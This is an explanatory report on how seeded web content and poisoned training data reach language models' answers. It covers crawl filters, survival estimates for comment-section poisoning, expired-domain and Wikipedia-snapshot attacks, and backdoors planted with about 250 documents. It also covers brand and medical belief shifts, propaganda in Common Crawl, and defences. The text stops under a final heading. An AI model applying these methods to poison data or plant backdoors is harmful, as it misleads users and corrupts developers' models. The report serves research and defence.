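# How seeded web content and poisoned data shape what AI models say, and who is responsible

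## How published text reaches a model's answers

Content seeding means publishing text so that AI models will learn or retrieve it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) recounts how a BBC reporter spent twenty minutes in February 2026 writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Within a day, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's chatbot Claude was not.

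The reporter needed no access to either company's systems. Text that a stranger publishes on a web page can get into a model's answers by two routes. In the training route, the developer (the organisation that trains the model) collects the page with a vast number of others, and the model learns from them. In the retrieval route, a system fetches the page when somebody asks a question, and the model answers from it.

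People often confuse training with retrieval. The title of Schneier's post suggests training, but the hot-dog page must have reached the answers through retrieval, because the main stage of training alone takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Chinese researcher on businesses that "deliberately train AI models" with promotional articles, but the case under discussion was an invented wristband that two chatbots began recommending within hours, which is also far too fast for training. The confusion matters because the two routes differ in how quickly they work, what trace they leave and what anyone can do about them afterwards.

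### The training route

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers using examples.

The examples come mostly from the web. Crawlers, programs that visit and copy pages, gather the raw text. Developers then filter it to reduce harmful material, remove duplicates and improve the balance of topics and sources. The remaining text is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and each time the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant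 by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

A seeded sentence affects training in the same way as any other. If it passes the filters, it nudges the model's weights towards its wording and the associations it contains, such as a brand name next to the word "reliable". *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how people can seed text without owning a website, by posting in comment sections and discussion pages on other people's sites. Crawlers later copy these posts with the rest of the page. The method resembles an ordinary influence campaign run through automated accounts, but the best sites and wording for reaching a crawler may differ from those for reaching human readers.

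Text that reaches a model through training affects its answers slowly, because crawling, filtering, both stages of training and release must all happen first. The effect is also diffuse, because pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and no particular place in the weights holds a given page. When the model later produces a claim it learned this way, it has no link to the source.

Undoing the effect is harder still. A developer could delete the text from the training set and retrain from scratch, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible in most cases. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, methods that try to remove the influence of chosen texts from a finished model without changing its other abilities. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested several widely used methods and found that most fail to remove a text's full influence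 when the training set also contains similar texts. Seeders (people who place content in order to influence a model's answers) have a strong incentive to create this situation by publishing the same claim many times in slightly different words. A survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, adds that tests on the model alone cannot show that the influence is gone from the stores and memories attached to it, or that it will not return after later updates.

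Taking down a web page does not remove what a model has already learned from it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about personal data, noting that a model may still give out a phone number after someone has withdrawn it from the web. A company can add a filter to the finished product to block a particular answer, but the filter does not change the model's weights.

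### The retrieval route

A model by itself cannot access the web. The operator, the organisation that offers it to the public, builds a larger system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. An answer engine is a system that searches the web and returns a written answer, usually with citations, which are links to the pages it presents as its sources.

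*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the user's question into search queries, and a search service returns candidate pages. Another program scores these for relevance and credibility. The best passages go into the prompt (the text the model receives) with the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it does not change the model's weights.

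A model with web search doesn't cite most of the pages it reads. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked a small OpenAI model with web search 651 questions about American home internet. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three.

This route can be very fast. Liu and colleagues published articles about a concept they had made up, and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, cited them the next day. ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin began citing them between the third and fifth days. The effect is also largely reversible, since a website can delete the page or an operator can stop drawing on the site, but reversal takes time. The researchers deleted all their articles after eleven days and citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted pages when the observations ended on day fifteen, probably from stored copies or an outdated index.

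A citation gives an investigator somewhere to start, but the training route leaves none. Citations are still weaker evidence than they look, because retrieved text can shape an answer that does not link to it, and a link does not prove that the model used anything distinctive from the page. Systems also skip the search for some questions, and the model then answers from its weights alone. About 31% of the ChatGPT answers that Chen and Koudas collected had no citation, and most of these were answers to questions for which the engine did not search when they reran it.

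### Where the routes meet

Chen and Koudas provide the best evidence that published text reaches answers through both search and the model's weights in the same product. In their rerun of ChatGPT, all 22,315 links led to pages that its search had just returned. But when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, 46% of the time no cited page named it either. Some of those names may have come from pages the system read but did not cite, so the figure is not an exact measure of how many came from the model's weights. The researchers also asked the model to recommend brands with search switched off. Among brands with equal support from cited pages, those the model had recommended without search had 5.8 times the odds of appearing in the answer with search on.

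Text that a model learned in training may also influence which pages it finds when it searches. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time when the model had also recommended that brand without searching, and 11% of the time otherwise. This is an association and doesn't establish the cause, since well-known brands differ from obscure ones in many other ways. The tests also used small models through programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the consumer apps.

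Retrieval seems to be the main way obscure names reach a model's answers. In a second market, software for architecture and engineering firms, the OpenAI model hardly mentioned the vendors without search. The odds that ChatGPT's answer named a vendor were almost forty times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with about four times as high for the big internet providers.

A single web page can reach a model's answers through both training and search. OpenAI runs a crawler called GPTBot for training and another called OAI-SearchBot for search, and a site's owner can allow or refuse each separately in robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A change to the search setting takes about a day to take effect. Refusing GPTBot asks OpenAI not to train on the site's content, but does not change existing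 model weights. Search Engine World, a site for webmasters, reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced support for a shared signal that lets publishers refuse training by several companies at once. These controls protect publishers who want to keep their content out, whereas a seeder wants content included and, when posting on someone else's platform, depends on that platform's settings.

### Seeding, poisoning and their neighbours

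Data poisoning means placing data in a model's training set or retrieval sources to make its outputs worse, false or biased. It overlaps with content seeding, and the hot-dog page was an example of both. But a manufacturer that publishes accurate specifications in a form that answer engines can easily use is seeding content without poisoning anything. Poisoning can also happen without publication, as when an employee slips corrupted files into a training set from inside the company.

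By this definition, whether a text counts as poisoning depends on its author's aim, so falsehood alone does not settle the matter. Flooding the web with true but one-sided reports about a rival, so that models will give a slanted picture, is poisoning because the aim is a biased output. A person who publishes an error in good faith, believing it is a correction and hoping models will pick it up, is seeding false text without that aim. Outsiders can usually check whether a text is true, but they can much less often check why its author wrote it.

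Neither seeding web content nor poisoning training data requires hacking. The publisher in the study by Liu and colleagues could register accounts and post on public websites, but had no access to weights, search indexes, ranking programs or training data. Only a model's developer can change its weights directly, unless the weights are public, in which case anyone can download and modify a copy. A prompt ordinarily affects only the conversation of the person who typed it, whereas seeded text turns up in strangers' conversations with the model.

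Prompt injection is closer to seeding. Someone writes a command to the model into a web page, often where human visitors will not see it, hoping that a system reading the page will follow it. Liu and colleagues instead presented their posts as "normal evidence rather than adversarial instructions". The difference matters for defence because a developer can train a model to disregard commands in web pages but not statements, which are what the system searches the web to find.

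### Earlier forms

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). Others learned to raise the ranking of pages they did not own. Google ranked a page higher for a phrase if enough other pages used that phrase in their links to it, so people could agree on a phrase and link it to a page they had chosen. Around the 2004 US presidential election, such "Google bombs" made a search for "miserable failure" return George W. Bush's official biography and a search for "waffles" return John Kerry's website. By January 2007 Google had changed its ranking to counter the best-known ones. Here too, strangers changed a system's output by ordinary publishing, but searchers still saw a list of links and could judge each source before reading it.

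In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn directly from the public. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, some of which it was simply repeating at their request, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Generative engine optimization (GEO), the commercial successor to SEO, is the practice of writing and placing content so that answer engines mention, cite or recommend it. SEO skills carry over only partly. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not in Google's top 50 results for the same queries, although for about half of the pages Google listed the website they came from.

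### The parties

Sadeddine and colleagues divide the people around a language model into content creators, developers, providers, end users and society. This scheme fits a newspaper whose articles end up in a training set, but it has no separate category for people who write text so that a model will absorb it, or for those who pay them.

A purchase by Liu and colleagues illustrates most of the missing roles. Posing as researchers who wanted more visibility for a publication, they paid a Chinese GEO vendor $14. Within half an hour the vendor had put 13 posts about a fictitious imaging technique on five public websites, and within another hour Doubao was citing one of them. The researchers were the client, for whom the text was posted, and the vendor was the seeder. The five websites were hosting platforms, which carry the text and set the rules for posting. ByteDance was both the developer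 and the operator of Doubao. The user, who asks the question, normally sees the answer and its links but not the payment or who owns the account that posted the text.

The training route often adds a data supplier, which collects web text and passes it on to developers. One example is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on.

One person or company can hold several of these roles. The hot-dog reporter was a seeder with no client. ByteDance owns both Toutiao, one of the five websites where the vendor posted, and the answer engine Doubao. In the study, 25.9% of Doubao's citations went to ByteDance's own sites, 13.5 times the share those sites received from other companies' answer engines.

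## How seeded text gets into training data, and what filters it out

Seeded text enters a training set only if a crawler copies the page, an extraction program keeps the seeded words, and the result passes filters that discard most of what crawlers collect. Commercial developers publish little about these steps, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes them in detail for a training set called Dolma 3. About 97% of the documents in Dolma 3's pool come from Common Crawl.

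### From web page to training set

Website owners do the first filtering, since they can refuse crawlers in robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

These refusals have changed what training sets contain. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. Some, such as the BBC, are editorially independent, while governments control what the others publish. The controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump, which began in late 2024, probably came from independent outlets refusing crawlers,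 because their page counts fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets changed much less. Together, state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the shift probably matters most on subjects that few other sites cover.

A crawler saves a page's underlying code, and an extraction program then pulls out the readable text and drops menus and other boilerplate. Dolma 3 uses Resiliparse for this step. *DataComp-LM* (2024) had chosen Resiliparse over another extractor because it ran eight times as fast and led to similarly good models.

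The Olmo researchers started with 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based filters removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A language filter kept only English text. These steps left 38.8 billion documents.

Deduplication then removed three quarters of what remained. Deleting exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near copies, such as the same article posted on several sites with different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long repeated passages and left 9.7 billion. A seeder therefore gains little by posting the same text on a thousand sites, but a thousand differently worded texts making the same claim could all count as separate documents.

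Finally, a quality classifier scored each document. This small program had learned to tell ordinary web pages from examples of desirable text, in this case mostly explanations and conversations with chatbots. The researchers dropped low-scoring documents and repeated high-scoring ones. In one example they give, the bottom 40% are removed and the top 5% are each included seven times, so a seeded page that scores well can enter the training data several times.

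### The HALFLIFE estimate

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much seeded text would survive this process if someone posted it in comment sections through automated accounts. The method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the step before:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

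P(injectable) is the chance that a stranger can add text to a randomly chosen page from the crawl. Of 181,857 pages scanned from a late-2025 crawl, 3.4% had comment sections.

P(captured) is the chance that the added text is still there after extraction. To avoid posting on live websites, the researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words, then extracted the text with Resiliparse, which kept 71.9% of the pairs.

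P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters, for which the researchers used those of Dolma 3. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of pages, the language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5%. The full estimate is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of crawled pages

At an inclusion rate of 0.0013, someone who wants *n* documents in the training set must try about *n* / 0.0013 pages. In one set of experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. Getting that many documents included would take roughly 190,000 pages.

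That figure counts pages picked at random, of which 96.6% have no comment section. An attacker who went only to pages with comments would need to post on about 6,300 of them. But in a larger count by the same researchers, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts without an account. If only those pages count as injectable, the estimate falls to about 0.03% and the number of random pages rises to around 820,000. The researchers regard anything up to a million as feasible for automated commenting, although saved pages do not show every protection a site has against bots.

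They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool and was the target of earlier poisoning research. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering and assumes a comment on every page that allows them, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. It still shows that comment sections give a seeder at least as much opportunity to plant text as Wikipedia does.

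The seeded comments had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with seeded ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, did not significantly improve survival either. This is probably because the filters score whole documents, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. The language filter also removed more than half of the pages that reached it, many of which a developer building a multilingual training set would keep. Pass rates may be quite different with other developers' crawlers and filters.

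Advertisements also put a stranger's words on other people's pages, but they don't work as a route into training data. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, and advertising networks use scripts to fill their slots when a visitor opens the page. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archive, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they opened 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the scripts, most of the advertisements loaded inside frames whose contents the extraction program cannot read. The little text outside those frames came from the advertising networks rather than the advertisers. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which publishers place on their pages themselves.

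Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test this step, the researchers inserted several kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then had an OpenAI model paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting removed most of the strange-looking text, with garbled characters surviving in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. It protected poorly against fluent persuasion, as claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

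### Wrong text that looks right

The Dolma 3 filters do not check whether a document is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical effect of this, using tools that opponents of AI crawlers already run on the web. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. Three reviewers checked 322 of its documents and found at least one error in 68%. Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless series of linked pages filled with generated nonsense.

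In its crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and a similar maze on a blogger's site. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents from the finished FineWeb set and found one Nepenthes page.

They then ran Poison Fountain's text through the filters of three public training sets, along with unfiltered web pages and genuine technical documentation, which the text resembles.

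| Share that passed | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters removed most of the false text, but they removed an even larger share of the genuine documentation. The format of technical writing triggered the filters, so the false text's low survival rate doesn't show that they detected its errors. Unfiltered pages passed the filters less often than Poison Fountain text, partly because only 28% of those pages were in English.

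The results were starker for computer code, where filters for a public code collection passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code. Errors affected 66.5% of the poisoned files before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues assumed that someone had uploaded the code to a public repository, and they did not train a model on any of the output.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

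In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for state propaganda in the Common Crawl archive. It concentrated on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in bulk, apparently to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to copy.

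A developer's filters may still remove a page that is in the archive, so DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned particular texts. It gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not gone through post-training and so continued whatever text it received. If the model continues at length in the article's own words, it has very probably trained on them.

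The model completed almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model could not reproduce text from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from one of the campaign's sites.

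Glassbridge, a network of websites run by Chinese public relations firms, mostly failed at an earlier stage. Its pages load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so the pages that DFRLab checked were empty in its archive. Press releases on the same sites loaded without JavaScript, and the model reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word.

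DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is a fair reading for the RT article and the press release, although the model may have learned them from copies on other sites. For the Pravda network, the evidence shows only that its pages are in the archive. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed, and DFRLab describes the model as about two generations behind the leading systems. Forty thousand pages is also very few compared with the roughly two billion in each crawl. The Doppelgänger result is also hard to interpret, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

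### Two earlier attacks

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstrations that outsiders could get content into large training sets. The attacks exploited the delay between when someone checks a web page and when someone copies it.

One attack targets image collections that are published as lists of web addresses with captions, from which each user downloads the images. Compilers publish them this way to save storage and avoid copyright trouble. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, so anyone can buy those domains and put different images at the listed addresses. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images. They bought a few domains for each of ten collections, served no images from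 them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had used the method maliciously.

The other attack concerned Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia releases on a regular schedule. An edit made just before the copying program reaches an article stays in that copy even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These figures don't account for Wikipedia blocking anyone who edits at that scale.

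The image attack is now easier to prevent. Six of the collections publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and the most popular download program can check it. Three collections released later had no hashes. Checking also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

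For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each copy to give editors time to catch vandalism. A one-day delay would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. The weakness matters less to English models than it once did. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words that trained BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but about 0.04% of the text in the final Dolma 3 mix.

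Neither remedy works for Common Crawl. Nobody has a trusted original of the web to compare the crawl with, and no group of editors reviews changes across the web.

### Defences and their costs

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes, but does not test, three changes to how developers prepare web text. One is comment-aware extraction, in which the program that extracts a page's text deletes comments or filters them separately. This looks feasible because one publishing system, WordPress, runs 85% of the pages where the researchers found comments. The drawback is losing genuine discussion, including comments that correct the article above them.

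Developers could also compare snapshots of the same page from successive crawls and flag pages where new user text has appeared. But this would flag every active discussion, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, there is no realistic limit on how much a legitimate web page may change. The comparison would also have to come before deduplication, which can discard the earlier snapshots. When Dolma 3's compilers found several near copies of a document, they kept the most recent, which is the one most likely to contain a late addition.

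The remaining proposal is provenance filtering, which judges a text by where it comes from. The paper proposes it for pages where anyone can post, but developers can also use it against known propaganda outlets. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe training a model for 34 European languages at the Latvian company Tilde. They blocked the Pravda network and sites under European Union sanctions. They still found Russian propaganda in what was left, so they sorted the Russian documents by topic and removed groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents in all. They acknowledge that such heavy filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums, and that some contamination probably remains. They did not measure whether the filtering made the model's answers less biased.

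Blocklists also miss propaganda on sites that nobody has listed. In *SWARM* (2026), trained reviewers labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a known Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported one, because mainstream sites published such material too. Language models that read the text did better, but the best scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook an article about a narrative for one that endorsed it. A developer who filtered training data this way would risk deleting reporting that rebuts the propaganda.

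All of these losses do more harm in languages with little text online. In the multilingual version of FineWeb, Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian. Government-controlled outlets account for more than half of the Uyghur state-media pages, so blocking only those outlets would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur text, along with any ordinary news in it. Keeping them gives a few governments a lot of influence over what a model learns in that language. Other seeders also need fewer pages to make up a given share of the text in these languages, and developers may unintentionally increase that share. Tilde, for example, repeated text from smaller languages up to two and a half times to balance its languages, which would also have repeated any seeded pages that had passed the filters.

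## What seeded text does to a model that trains on it

How strongly seeded text affects a model probably depends on how much other text covers the same point. In pretraining a model learns to predict how a passage continues, so after any given opening it moves towards the mix of continuations in its data. Suppose that *n* seeded documents follow an opening with the words a seeder wants, and *m* other documents follow it with something else. The seeded version then makes up this share of the relevant text:

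n / (n + m)

A backdoor's trigger can be a string of characters that nobody else uses, which makes *m* close to zero. In that case, 250 seeded documents supply nearly all the training text that follows the string, and adding billions of ordinary pages doesn't change this. The seeder only needs enough documents for the model to learn the pattern, so whether the backdoor works should depend on the number of seeded documents.

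A seeded claim about a familiar subject can be contradicted by other text in the training set. If 250 seeded documents call one car brand more reliable than another and 250 other documents call it less reliable, the seeded documents make up half the relevant text. A training set twenty times as large, collected from the same web, would contain about 5,000 opposing documents. With still only 250 seeded documents, the seeded share would fall below 5%. For such claims, the share of seeded documents should therefore matter more than their number, and seeders would have to write more as training sets grow.

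This explanation concerns the poisoned share of the text on one question, whereas experimenters usually report poison as a share of the whole training set. A few hundred pages are a negligible part of the web, but they may be most of what exists about a small company. Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable content a data void. By this reasoning, a false claim placed in a data void should work much like a trigger.

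The experiments so far fit this explanation well for triggers but only partly for beliefs, a term some researchers use for a model's tendency to prefer one answer to another.

### Rare triggers

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many documents a backdoor needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). To make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, the researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

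The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but in none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% in the largest model's. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less probable. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged writing, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents.

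The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also trained the two smallest models on half and double the standard amount of text to separate the effect of data from that of model size. Anthropic's charts of these runs show that the backdoor appeared in the 600-million-parameter model after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. The charts also suggest that small models are, if anything, harder to poison, since the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly with 250 poisoned documents.

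Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into a single training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour.

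An earlier study found a similar threshold. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on 100 billion tokens each. A gibberish trigger clearly worked when poison made up 0.001% of the text, or a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that amount. In the later study, the 250 documents that worked came to about 420,000 tokens, and the 100 that failed came to about 168,000. Because every training set in the earlier study was the same size, its results can't show whether success depends on the amount of poison or its share of the text.

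None of this shows that 250 documents can change a model's answers about a subject its training data already covers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether poisoning changed what a model states as fact, or whether their pretraining backdoors survived post-training. They did train a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But they planted that backdoor during fine-tuning, which follows pretraining and uses a much smaller set of chosen examples that people who publish on the web can't normally add to.

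The largest models train on trillions of tokens, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for models larger than those tested or for more complex behaviours. The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a seeder posting comments might have to try hundreds of thousands of pages to get 250 past the filters.

A developer who searches the training data for a trigger and its planted response may find neither and still have a poisoned model. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data. They calculated how training on the secret prompt and response would change a model's weights, then searched for other text that would push the weights in nearly the same direction. They had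 to poison less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They intended the method for dataset owners who want to prove that a developer trained on their data.

The sample of such text that Bouaziz and colleagues printed is a jumble of words and fragments, although *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes this kind of text as "benign-looking". They ran a standard quality classifier on their poisoned texts, and it rated all of them low quality. Producing them also takes a lot of computing power and some knowledge of the target model, including how it divides text into tokens. Indirect poisoning is therefore a weak threat in this form, but a version in fluent prose would be much harder to catch.

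### Claims about familiar subjects

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied how much of the text on the same question was false, which is the quantity that should matter if the explanation is right. They continued pretraining finished Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. Some texts gave the right answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

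When 10% of the texts were false, the models favoured the wrong answer 5–9% of the time. When half were false, they still favoured it only 27–33% of the time, presumably because they had learned the right answer in their original training. The rate rose to more than 55% when at least 90% of the texts were false.

These results support the idea that competing text protects a belief, but they don't establish that the share of false texts matters more than their number, because the total amount of text stayed the same and both rose together. Common facts also shifted more than specialised ones, which goes against the idea, since the original training data presumably contained far more correct statements of the common facts. The models also tended to switch answers suddenly after long periods without change, so a small increase in false text can sometimes have a large effect.

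*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested brand preferences in models trained from scratch, using three pairs of competitors (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). The researchers wrote short questions with answers favouring the first brand in each pair, mixed them into the web text from Dolma 3 at three rates, and trained models of five sizes. They scored each model by comparing the probability it gave to new answers favouring the promoted brand with the probability it gave to the same answers with the names swapped, so a score of 50% means no preference. The table shows how many points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning, a part of post-training in which the model learns from example requests and answers.

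| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
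| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The poisoned share of the training set does not by itself explain the results before tuning. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a share of 0.001% meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At that share, the effect rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

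Models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens often shifted by similar amounts, even when the poisoning rates differed tenfold. About 260,000 poisoned tokens raised the 65-million-parameter model's score by 9.5 points at a rate of 0.01%, and about 280,000 raised the 709-million-parameter model's score by 11.1 points at 0.001%. But roughly 600,000 tokens at the higher rate moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 at the lower rate moved the largest model by only 11.2. Model size also varied, and larger models may learn more from each example, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of the rate.

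In this experiment, brand preferences behaved more like triggers than the explanation predicts for a familiar subject. The brands are famous, but the questions were narrow, such as which company's planes pilots prefer to fly. Perhaps few web pages answer such questions directly, in which case the training data contained little to offset the planted answers. To test this, researchers would have to count how many training documents already answer each question.

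The experiment also used far more repetition than a seeder could easily arrange. Each run used only 40 short texts as poison, so each text must have appeared about 20,000 times in the largest model's training data at the highest poisoning rate. Deduplication might remove some of those copies from a real training set, but it could miss short comments repeated on otherwise different pages.

False medical claims have also had an effect at low rates. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public training set, and tested models trained on the result. According to the researchers' figures, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, harmful content increased by 4.8% when they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation.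 That took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The false articles were 0.001% of the training set but must have been a much larger share of its text about vaccines. This result alone also can't show whether the effect depends on the number of false articles or on their share of the text.

Share is a more natural measure of damage to a model's general quality, since the poison then competes with all the clean text and not just the part on one subject. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on ordinary text. They found that the relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

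Δ ≈ Cε^a

*C* and *a* are fitted to the results. Both changed with model size and training length, so values from one model cannot be used to predict the damage to another. Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares than the backdoor studies and did not test a trigger or a belief.

### What survives post-training

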